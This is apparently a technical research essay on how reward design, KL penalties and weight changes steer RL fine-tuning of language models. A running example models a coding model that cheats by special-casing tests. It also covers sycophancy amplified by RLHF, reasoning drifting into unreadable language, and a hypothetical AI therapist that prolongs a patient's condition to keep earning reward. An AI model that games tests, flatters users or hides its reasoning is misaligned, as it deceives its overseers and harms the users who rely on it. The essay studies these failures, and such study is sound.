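A designer can also use a tie by adding a small reward that favours the preferred outputs among those the main reward scores equally. Xu's example is the length penalty described earlier from *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), which is 0.0003 for each token over or under the requested length. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on maths problems, each with an instruction to think for n tokens, where n was drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. After 700 training steps, the average length was within about 3% of the request on maths problems and within 20 to 40% on other kinds of task.

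The penalty changed the model's behaviour, but it did more than break ties. A tie-breaker has to be too small to override the main reward. Here, the penalty for missing the target by more than 3,333 tokens is larger than the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length would score higher. Smaller misses matter too when longer reasoning improves the chance of success. If going 1,000 tokens over the target raises that chance from 50% to 70%, the expected reward for correctness rises by 0.20, but the penalty is 0.30.

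Aggarwal and Welleck say the weight sets a trade-off between correctness and length. Their model was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without length control, mainly because of hard competition problems on which unconstrained models write at great length. They trained a second version to stay under a maximum length, using a reward that is never lower for a correct answer than for a wrong one. That version was as accurate as the uncontrolled model and could save tokens on easy problems.

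### What a jump costs the designer

When the optimal policy switches at a tie, the old and new policies earn the same under the reward function where the tie occurs. How much the designers lose from the switch depends on how far that reward function is from what they want. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the proxy reward used in training, and suppose they differ by at most e for every text and token.

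Suppose the true reward r and the proxy reward r̂ differ by at most e at each step, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. For any fixed policy, the total discounted rewards under r and r̂ then differ by at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ). Let π* be the best policy under r and π̂ the best policy under r̂.

- The true value of π̂ is at least its proxy value minus e/(1 − γ).
- The proxy value of π̂ is at least that of π*, because π̂ is optimal for the proxy.
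- The proxy value of π* is at least its true value minus e/(1 − γ).

Together, these imply that **the true value of π̂ is at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the best possible.** If training stops short of the proxy's optimum, the shortfall in proxy value adds to this bound.

If the whole output is treated as a single action, the bound is 2e. Designers who optimize a proxy that is within 0.01 of the true reward for every output lose at most 0.02 of true reward, however different the model's outputs look. The loss reaches 0.02 if, for example, two outputs have true rewards of 0.02 and 0, the proxy gives both 0.01, and the model picks the worse one.

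So a policy cliff is harmless if the proxy is accurate everywhere, but the proxy in the coding example is not. Suppose the designers value an honest attempt at 0.60, as the grader does, and cheating at 0. Raising the penalty from 0.29 to 0.31 moves it past the tie at 0.30, so the optimal policy switches from cheating to an honest attempt. The best attainable proxy reward changes by only 0.01, but the designers gain 0.60. Their loss at 0.29 comes from the grader's error of 0.61 on cheating, and it is within the bound of twice that error, 1.22.

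### Errors that the average hides

Developers usually check a reward model on typical outputs, and a small average error can hide a large error on rare outputs. The coding model's reference policy cheats 5% of the time. If the grader is right about everything except cheating, its average error at a penalty of 0.29 is only 0.03. Optimization then moves all the probability to the outputs the grader overrates. Lukas's *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* summarizes a mathematical analysis of this problem. For many realistic distributions of training data, a reward model can fit the data well while its optimal policy still has high regret, meaning a large loss in true value.

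Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately produced a loss of this kind. They trained reward models on pairs of answers. In most pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the two answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting rewards, three times for each mixture of pairs. When 20% of the pairs favoured hedging, the model hedged more and more, and its correctness rose at first and then fell. By step 112, its answer to a riddle began "You could be a Casino possibly". At 10%, the decline in correctness was milder.

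Correctness suffered, so the preference for hedging must have done more than break ties. Perhaps the reward model, which had seen few heavily hedged answers, rewarded hedging more than correctness. Hedging may also have been easier to learn. Viswanathan and colleagues restored the ties by grouping outputs with nearly equal scores and giving every output in a group the same reward. The model then hedged less without becoming less correct. Xu sees ties as the source of instability, but here they protected the model because equal rewards left no differences for training to exploit. However, the experiments used only one base model and one training algorithm.

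Outputs can also earn the same proxy reward while differing in something it doesn't measure. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that if only the final answer earns reward, a model's language can drift without limit from human language while its expected reward never falls. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions limits the drift, because the model has to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer. Unlimited drift is consistent with the regret bound. If the designers want reasoning that people can read and check, an unreadable solution's true reward is far below its proxy reward, so e is large even though the grader never misjudges an answer.

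Sullivan and Koller's theorem shows only that rewarding a model for its answers permits drift. In their experiments, drift arose mainly when the original model couldn't already do the task, and separate training runs from the same model and data developed different language. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best attainable reward, but this result depends partly on how they measure drift. The optimal policy always gives the single most likely answer, and their measure, a KL divergence from human language to the model, goes to infinity as the probability of the other answers goes to zero. This can happen even if the wording of the reasoning stays the same, which they still count as drift.

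### A slight error that leads to the worst policy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a theorem that seems to contradict the regret bound. In their example, a slightly wrong reward leads to the worst possible policy. An agent moves among three states, and at each step it can choose to move or, in the first two, to stay:

- The common state gives a reward of 0. Moving leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability p, and otherwise the agent remains where it is.
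- The instrumental goal, a stepping stone, gives a reward of −1. Moving leads to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designers want the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves averages p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p), which is about 9.8 if p is 0.01 and M is 1,000. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever averages −1, the lowest possible average.

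Now suppose the proxy gives the agent some credit for being in a promising position. It mixes the true reward with the value of each state, which measures how much reward an agent can expect from there on:

proxy reward = (1 − λ) · true reward + λ · value.

The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. The table gives the figures for λ = 0.1, with values measured relative to the common state.

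| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979 | 97 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990 | 999 |

Staying at the instrumental goal now earns 97 per step. Always moving earns an average of only 10.7 per step, because each visit to the terminal goal sends the agent back for a long wait in the common state. The agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed λ above zero, however small, if p is below λ/3 and M is above 9/λ².

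With p = 0.01 and M = 1,000, the optimal policy under the proxy switches at a λ of about 0.011, where always moving and staying at the instrumental goal tie. At this policy cliff, a slightly larger λ drops the true average from 9.8 to −1.

It doesn't violate the regret bound, because the mixing weight is slight but the error isn't. For average rewards, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears: an error of at most e in every state shifts any policy's average by at most e, so the loss is at most 2e. At the switch, the proxy overrates the instrumental goal by about 10.9, so the bound permits a loss of 21.8, and the actual loss is 10.8. (Adding the same constant to every proxy reward doesn't change which policy is best, and the most favourable constant brings the bound down to 11.0, so it is nearly exact here.)

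The error at the instrumental goal is roughly λM, which grows without limit as M does. A designer who compared this error with the largest reward, M, would underestimate how much it matters, because the agent can rarely collect M and the best policy earns only about pM per step.

Such proxies arise naturally when the reward is learned from people's choices. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. People are likely to prefer a path towards the treasure to one away from it, even if neither reaches it, and a standard reward model treats that preference as evidence of reward earned along the path. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps according to where they lead, the standard method learns the value function itself, which corresponds to λ = 1. With p = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 then produces the worst policy.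 Marklund and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed the ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble where high-reward states are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. A language model that writes one answer and receives one reward cannot stay in such a state, but an agent that works with someone for months and earns reward for progress can. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute and nothing more once the patient recovers, so its best policy is to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

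## What a penalty for leaving the original model does to the response

The policies that jumped in the previous sections maximized reward alone. Adding a KL penalty with any positive weight β removes the jumps, because the best policy is then unique and changes continuously with the reward. But at the small values of β in common use, the change can be so steep that a developer couldn't tell it from a jump.

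### The best policy under a KL penalty

The objective is J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the KL divergence is the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier, which amounts to the following. Adding a little probability to the output y changes the objective at the rate

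r(y) − β · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1].

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every output, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from one output to another. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

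To see that nothing else is optimal, take any policy π and compare it with π*. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows,

β log Z − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. So the value function is β log Z, and only π* attains it. The formula for π* is continuous in every reward, so the best policy changes continuously as the rewards change.

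The same identity can be used to calculate how far a model is from π* if training stops early. A policy that falls short of the maximum by ε has a KL divergence of exactly ε/β from π*. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of behaviour then differs from its probability under π* by at most √(ε/(2β)). For a shortfall of 0.005, this limit is 16 percentage points at β = 0.1 and 50 points at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001 it exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

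### How far the policy can move

Xu proves a continuity theorem for a slightly different objective, which adds α times the policy's entropy at each token. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. If no reward changes by more than e, then after any text

total variation distance ≤ e / (2α(1 − γ)),

where the total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. The proof has two steps. The values of tokens move by at most e/(1 − γ), for the same reason as without the entropy term. The policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), and a change of at most d in every Q moves at most d/(2α) of its probability.

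The theorem also applies to the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average of log π_ref. A KL penalty of strength β is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus of weight β plus a reward of β log π_ref, which doesn't change when developers edit r. So the bound holds with α = β. If we treat the whole output as one action, the bound no longer depends on γ and becomes e/(2β).

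The bound can be quite tight. Raising the penalty for special-casing the tests from 0 to 0.10 lowers one reward by 0.10. Adding 0.05 to every reward doesn't affect the policy, so this is equivalent to lowering that reward by 0.05 and raising the others by 0.05. At β = 0.1, the bound is 0.25, and the policy actually moves by 0.243.

But the bound grows like 1/β. At β = 0.001, the penalty strength in Xu's own experiment, the bound allows a reward edit of 0.002 to produce a completely different policy, so the theorem guarantees continuity but little else of practical use.

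### Continuous but not gradual

For the coding model, the formula gives these rates of cheating:

| Penalty t | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 58.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 6.5% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.9% | 16% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 10% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 6.7% | anything |
| 0.40 | 4.9% | 2.5% | almost 0% | 0% |

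At β = 0.1, cheating falls gradually as the penalty rises. At β = 0.01, it hardly changes until the penalty reaches about 0.25, then falls from 90% to 10% while the penalty rises by only 0.044. A developer who tried penalties of 0.20 and 0.30 would reasonably conclude that the cheating rate had dropped discontinuously.

The width of this transition follows from the ratio of two probabilities, in which Z cancels:

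π*(C)/π*(H) = (0.05/0.70) · exp((0.30 − t)/β).

The ratio falls from 9 to 1/9 when t rises by 2β log 9, or about 4.4β. Dividing β by ten makes this transition one-tenth as wide.

The KL term also makes the switch from cheating to honesty happen at a lower penalty. The reference model is 14 times as likely to be honest as to cheat, so the reward for cheating must be β log 14 higher than the reward for honesty for the two to be equally likely. At β = 0.01, this happens at a penalty of 0.274, where cheating still has the higher reward.

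If β is too large, the model barely responds to the grader. At β = 1, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.40 lowers cheating by only about two percentage points. Xu notes that smoothing also lowers reward because the policy spreads probability over inferior outputs, possibly including subtly flawed or fabricated ones. At a penalty of 0.40 and β = 0.1, the coding model still cheats 2.5% of the time and gives up 1.7% of the time, even though an honest attempt would earn more than either.

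### What happens as β goes to zero

As β shrinks toward zero, the probability of every output with less than the maximum reward falls to zero, and the outputs that tie for best keep their proportions from the reference model. In this limit, the coding model's response again jumps at a penalty of 0.30. At exactly 0.30, the limit is 93.3% honest and 6.7% cheating, which is the reference model's ratio of 14 to 1, so the KL penalty selects one of the many policies that tie.

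Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies this limit for graders that only pass or fail an output. The limiting policy, which Dymetman calls the filtered model, is equivalent to sampling from the reference model and discarding every failure. It has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any policy that always passes. If the reference model passes with probability A, that divergence is log(1/A), which is only 2.3 for a model that passes one time in ten. At β = 0.001, going from 10% to perfect accuracy therefore raises the reward by 0.9 and the penalty by 0.0023.

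The same β can have very different effects on different models. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the reference model already passes 90% of the time, any finite β pushes the pass rate above 90%.

The filtered model would be a good result, since it answers correctly and keeps the reference model's variety. In practice, reinforcement learning often reduces variety, and a model may end up giving one or a few answers where many would do, which researchers call mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself is largely to blame, and they give two reasons:

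- Small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, if one output earns 0.1 more than an equally familiar one, it becomes more than 10^43 times as likely.
- Outputs with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every β. A correct answer that was rare compared with other correct answers stays rare compared with them, however much the developers weaken the penalty.

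*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every output a positive probability. Both this result and the seemingly opposite one above are correct, because a positive probability can be as small as 10^−43, and an output that unlikely will never be seen in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either a 1 or a 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most of these runs produced 1, which the original model favoured.

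This result only partly supports the explanation. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, a model that gives only one answer has moved away from the optimum. Any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction. Something in training other than the objective must have contributed.

The formula did help GX-Chen and colleagues find a remedy. They raised the reward of the rarer good answers just enough to cancel their lower reference probability, which makes all good answers equally likely at the optimum. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

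### When the network can't represent the ideal policy

Dymetman offers another explanation for collapse. The derivation assumes that the model can adopt any policy, but a real network can represent only some policies. It may be unable to represent the filtered model, which requires the right next-token probabilities at every point in every possible text, and it can memorize one correct output much more easily.

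The network is then limited to imperfect policies. The difference in the objective between any two is the difference in pass rate minus β times the difference in KL divergence, so for small enough β, the policy with the higher pass rate scores higher. In one of Dymetman's examples, one policy passes 93% of the time and is close to the filtered model, while another passes 98% of the time but puts nearly all its probability on a single output. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher.

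Dymetman also works through a miniature language model whose outputs are three tokens long, each token being 0, 1 or 2. An output passes if its first and last tokens match, which nine of the 27 possible outputs do. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third token can't depend directly on the first. It can pass most easily by repeating the same token. At β = 0.2 the optimized model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six passing outputs, which the optimized model rarely produces.

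Large language models can look back much further than one token, so it is unclear how severe this problem is for them. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem. (A version of the toy model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small β, because of the path that training took.)

One approach is to train a model to match the filtered model directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), by Kruszewski and colleagues, does this with other measures of divergence, some of which reward a model for covering all the correct outputs. Dymetman reports that the measures that put more weight on coverage gave more diverse outputs, with some loss of precision.

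### The same formula in economics

In the logit model of choice, which economists have used for decades, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(u/s), where u is the option's utility and s measures how noisy the choice is. This is the KL-regularized policy with equal reference probabilities and s in place of β.

Unequal reference probabilities remove a well-known oddity of the logit model. If a city paints half its red buses blue, a logit model that treats the colours as separate options predicts that more people will take the bus. In fine-tuning, if the reference model divides its 5% chance of cheating between two wordings with the same reward, the total probability of cheating after training is the same as it would be with one wording.

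The resemblance is even closer in the theory of rational inattention, which puts a penalty on attention. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, 2015) models a person who doesn't know what the options are worth but can learn about them. The penalty for learning is proportional to the mutual information between the options' values and the person's choice, which measures how much the choice depends on those values. Matějka and McKay prove that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its prior probability times exp(value/λ), where λ is the penalty per unit of information. This is the same formula as for the fine-tuned model.

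Unlike a fine-tuned model, whose reference probabilities are fixed, the inattentive person also chooses the prior to suit the situations they might face. The prior is how often they would pick each option on average across those situations.

The coding model's response is smooth because its prior is fixed. An inattentive person facing the same options can choose their habits to suit the penalty. If they know that the penalty is always 0.40, they can make honesty a habit that needs no attention, and never cheat. If they know that it is always 0.20, they will always cheat. Their best choice jumps at 0.30, however much effort attention takes.

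Some developers come closer to choosing the prior by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. If each round of training reaches its optimum under the same reward, n rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(nr/β), the same as a single round with a penalty of β/n. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore produce the same steep response as one round at β = 0.01.

### How much of the penalty is left in current training

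*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes KL regularization as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, but the penalties are often tiny. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) notes that DeepSeek R1's developers used β = 0.001 and that DAPO, a popular training method for reasoning models, omits the KL penalty. At β = 0.001, a change of 0.0044 in the grader's penalty would move the coding model from 90% to 10% cheating.

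Researchers still disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) cites recent methods that drop it and other work that finds a carefully designed one improves both reasoning and stability. The paper also shows that the effective β can vary from prompt to prompt. If developers reward a model for succeeding at least once in k attempts, the optimal policy is the ordinary one with β divided by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is that optimal policy's chance of succeeding on a single attempt. With k = 4, the effective penalty is 250β on a problem the policy solves 90% of the time and about a third of β on one it solves 10% of the time.

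Strengthening the penalty may not help. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, until its score on held-out competition problems peaked, and then continued training with that best version as the reference model. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline that followed. A penalty of 1 prevented the decline, but the model also stopped improving.

Even when developers include the penalty, their code may not optimize the objective they wrote down. Computing the exact KL divergence requires summing over every possible output, so they estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues show that the usual way of doing this in GRPO gives a gradient that is wrong on average. Another common version applies no KL penalty on average. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the versions with correct gradients produced models that performed better on both similar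 problems and other subjects.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO may in effect penalize KL(π_ref ‖ π) rather than KL(π ‖ π_ref), which changes the formula for the optimal policy. With β = 0.1 and no penalty for cheating, a coding model trained on that objective would cheat about 73% of the time, instead of the 58.5% given by the standard formula. The standard formula can therefore predict the wrong response because of a detail in the training code, even if training converges perfectly.

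### Errors too large for the penalty

Developers also use the KL penalty to protect against a flawed reward. They hope that the reference model rarely produces outputs with badly inflated scores, so that moving towards those outputs incurs a large penalty. Whether this works depends on how quickly reward errors become rarer in the reference model as they get larger.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, very large ones are so rare that the penalty stops the policy from producing them often. Optimizing the error alone raises its average only from 0 to 1/β. Suppose instead that errors are heavy-tailed, and the reference model produces an output overrated by M with probability 1/M². For M = 1,000,000, that is one output in a trillion. A policy that produces such an output once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL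 divergence of only about 0.02 from it. Its expected proxy reward is higher by 1,000, but its true quality has hardly changed. With larger errors, produced more rarely, the gain grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Z is then infinite, and there is no optimal policy for any β.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When they measured the scores of open reward models, the errors looked light-tailed, which is encouraging, but they warn that errors in future sources of reward might not be light-tailed.

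A grader whose scores stay between 0 and 1 can't produce errors of this kind, but a milder version can still occur when β is small. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless output one time in a million, and the grader scores that output 1 and everything else 0. The optimal policy produces that output about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost every time at β = 0.01.

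## What must move when an objective changes

The formula for the KL-regularized policy gives an exact probability for every output, but it fails if the network can't represent that policy or the training code optimizes something slightly different. Predictions about the direction of change need far fewer assumptions. The most robust one follows from two comparisons and doesn't require continuity, concavity or a unique optimum.

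### The revealed-preference inequality

Suppose developers train a model on a reward r₀ and get the policy π₀, then repeat the training with a reward r₁ and get π₁. Everything else stays the same, including any penalty P(π) on the policy. If both runs reach the best available policy, each policy does at least as well as the other on its own objective:

E₀[r₀] − P(π₀) ≥ E₁[r₀] − P(π₁)

E₁[r₁] − P(π₁) ≥ E₀[r₁] − P(π₀)

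Here E₀ and E₁ are averages over outputs from π₀ and π₁. When we add the two lines, the penalties cancel, which leaves

Σ (π₁(y) − π₀(y)) · (r₁(y) − r₀(y)) ≥ 0.

So **the sum over all outputs of the change in reward times the change in how often the output occurs is never negative.** Economists call this a revealed preference argument because it uses only the fact that the chooser took one option when the other was available.

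Raising the coding model's penalty t lowers only the reward of C, so cheating can't become more common. By the same argument, with quantities instead of probabilities, a per-unit tax never raises a firm's output.

Now suppose the reward has a component b with weight w, and developers raise the weight from w₀ to w₁. The inequality implies that the expected score on b can't fall. Taken separately, the two comparisons also limit what the rise costs. Let B be the expected score on b, and let A be the rest of the objective, including the penalty. Then

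w₀ · (rise in B) ≤ fall in A ≤ w₁ · (rise in B).

If doubling the weight on brevity from 1 to 2 raises the brevity score by 0.05, the rest of the objective falls by between 0.05 and 0.10.

The prediction covers only the component whose weight changed. Predicting what happens to other behaviours requires further conditions, such as single crossing. The prediction also allows that component to stay the same, as when the penalty on cheating rises from 0 to 0.20 and the best policy still always cheats.

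### What a violation means

The inequality holds for any set of available policies, so it still applies when the network can represent only some policies. The penalty can take any form, known or unknown. But the available policies, the penalty and the distribution of inputs must be the same in both training runs, and both runs must reach the global optimum. If a component's score falls after its weight rises, at least one of these conditions has failed.

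Real training runs stop short of the optimum. If the two runs fall short by ε₀ and ε₁, raising the component's weight from w₀ to w₁ can lower its score by up to (ε₀ + ε₁)/(w₁ − w₀). For example, if each run falls short by 0.005, raising the weight by 0.1 could lower the score by as much as 0.10, so small weight changes make poor tests.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, ran a test of this kind on CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it with three loss functions that put weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 on the pneumonia cases, and averaged the predictions of 400 runs for each. The networks trained with the 0.7 weight did best on all three losses. If training picked the best network from a fixed set, the networks trained on each loss would have done best on that loss, so the researchers rejected this model of training (p =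 0.001).

Caplin and colleagues could not reject a model in which training minimizes the loss plus a fixed hidden cost, represented by P in the inequality. On the 0.99 loss, replacing the networks trained at 0.99 with those trained at 0.7 lowers the loss from 0.01370 to 0.01365. On the 0.7 loss, the opposite switch raises it from 0.03750 to 0.03762. The increase is larger than the decrease, as the inequality requires. The support is modest, since the condition held in only 53% of the data sets the researchers made by resampling their own.

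### The envelope theorem

Without a tax, the firm sells 40 units, so the first dollar of tax per unit costs it about 40 dollars. The firm will respond by selling slightly less, but this adjustment hardly affects profit near the top of the profit curve. The envelope theorem generalizes this result. The slope of the value function V(t) equals the slope of the objective f(x, t) in t, with x held fixed at its optimal value.

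*Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) showed that the formula holds for any choice set wherever the value function has a slope, whereas older proofs relied on convex choice sets and similar structure. To see why, let x be optimal at t. At any other parameter s, V(s) is at least f(x, s), because x is still available. The two are equal at s = t, so the difference V(s) − f(x, s) has its minimum there, and its slope at that point must be zero.

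For the coding model without a KL penalty, a small rise in t lowers a fixed policy's expected reward in proportion to how often the policy cheats. The best policy always cheats when t is below 0.30, so the value function has slope −1 there. Its slope is 0 above 0.30, and it has a corner at the tie. A theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1967 implies that the slope just to the right of a tie is the largest among the tied choices, here 0, and the slope just to the left is the smallest, here −1.

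Adding up the slopes shows that the total fall in the best attainable reward equals the area under the cheating rate. Developers could check training by comparing the reward their models attain at several penalties with how often those models cheat. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, proves that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, which is weaker than optimality. For example, a model that makes an honest attempt whatever the penalty passes the check, since its reward never changes and it never cheats, but it is not optimal at penalties below 0.30. It also satisfies the revealed-preference inequality.

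### Why the theorem protects only the proxy

When trained with β = 0.1 and no penalty for cheating, the coding model cheats 58.5% of the time. If developers raise the penalty to 0.10 and keep the old policy, the objective falls by 0.0585. If they retrain the model, the objective falls by 0.0462. Retraining therefore recovers only 0.012, although it cuts cheating to 34%.

If the designers value an honest attempt at 0.60 and cheating at 0, as before, and an admission of failure at 0.30, retraining raises the policy's true value from 0.247 to 0.392. That gain is about twelve times the gain in the proxy objective.

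The envelope theorem works because the policy maximizes the proxy objective, so small changes to the policy barely affect the proxy value. The same changes can raise or lower the true value substantially, because the policy generally doesn't maximize the true objective. A developer who sees the training objective barely change after a revision therefore can't conclude that the revision was harmless.

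### How fast a trait moves under a KL penalty

The KL-regularized policy also lets us predict the size of a response. Add a small amount δ · c(y) to the reward of each output y. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(δ · c(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For small δ, this amounts to multiplying by

1 + (δ/β) · (c(y) − E[c]).

Let g(y) be any trait of the output, such as its length, or 1 if it cheats and 0 otherwise. Averaging g under the new probabilities gives

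change in E[g] ≈ (δ/β) · Cov(g, c).

A trait g changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the changed reward component, divided by β. If g is that component, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative, which agrees with the revealed-preference inequality.

Developers can estimate the covariance without training a new model, by sampling outputs from the current model and scoring each for the trait and the component. This assumes that the current model is optimal for its current objective. The reference model is a safe starting point because it is optimal when every output earns the same reward.

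For cheating, the covariance is −p(1 − p), where p is the cheating rate. It is negative because the penalty lowers the reward. At β = 0.1 and no penalty, the covariance is −(0.585 × 0.415) = −0.243. The table compares the resulting predictions with the exact formula.

| Rise in penalty from 0 | Predicted fall in cheating | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.1 points | 12.4 points |
| 0.10 | 24.3 points | 24.4 points |
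| 0.20 | 48.6 points | 42.5 points |
| 0.30 | 72.8 points | 51.9 points |

The last prediction is impossible, since it would make the probability of cheating −14%. The prediction for 0.10 is unusually accurate because the cheating rate falls through 50%, where the response is steepest and nearly linear. When the penalty rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the formula predicts that cheating will fall by 6.1 points, but it actually falls by 4.0.

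Developers can get a better answer from the same samples by reweighting the outputs with the exponential factor instead of using the approximation. For a penalty of 0.30, each cheating output gets a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the reweighted cheating rate is 6.6%, the exact answer. Reweighting becomes unreliable when β is very small. At β = 0.001, an output that gains 0.01 in reward gets a weight of about 22,000, so outputs too rare to appear in the sample could determine the result.

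*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives both versions and applies them to sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. For a small change, sycophancy rises if sycophantic answers earn more reward on average than corrections. Under strong optimization, sycophancy can rise even if sycophantic answers earn less on average, because a few with extremely high rewards can outweigh the lower average. The effect vanishes if the model almost always, or almost never, agrees with the user.

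Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on questions where a user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question, and public reward models favoured agreement on about 30 to 40% of the questions. They then sampled N answers per question from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction, but picking the best of N answers involves no training, so it doesn't test whether training follows the formula.

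### What happens when developers change one reward weight

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that nobody had yet run standard revealed-preference tests on models trained with DPO and several related methods. However, many studies of language models change one reward weight and report the results, which allows a rough test. In the sweeps below, the results moved in the predicted direction, apart from a few small reversals.

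Penalties on length give the clearest results. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) describes training runs of a video-reasoning model in which only the weight on a length reward varied. Average output length was 1,180 tokens at a weight of 0, 931 at a weight of 1 and 468 at a weight of 4. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a study of a system that coordinates several language models, doubling the weight on token costs cut token use by about 30 to 33%. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that token use fell each time the penalty rose.

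If accuracy is the main part of the rest of the objective, it should not rise when the weight on length does, but in two experiments it did. In the video experiment, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 42.9% when that weight went from 0 to 1, and in *Think Dense, Not Long* a moderately stronger penalty improved accuracy on the easier of two mathematics benchmarks. Perhaps the runs with weaker penalties had not reached their optimum, though noise or differences between the benchmarks and the training problems could also explain such small gains.

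Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found small reversals. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. When they used their own algorithm, GDPO, and set the weight on the length reward to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition was 3.9%, 0.8%, 1.5% and 0.2%. The rise from 0.8% to 1.5% is about three answers out of 480, so it is very weak evidence against the inequality. GDPO also rescales each reward separately before applying the weights, so it doesn't maximize the weighted sum that the inequality assumes.

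Liu and colleagues conclude that changing weights doesn't reliably produce the intended priorities when one objective is much easier than another. This is compatible with the inequality, which gives the direction of any response but sets no minimum size. The original model exceeded the length limit on 85.6% of AIME answers, and even the smallest weight removed nearly all of these, so larger weights could change little. When the researchers gave the length reward only to correct answers, the overlong share fell at every step, from 32.8% to 12.3%.

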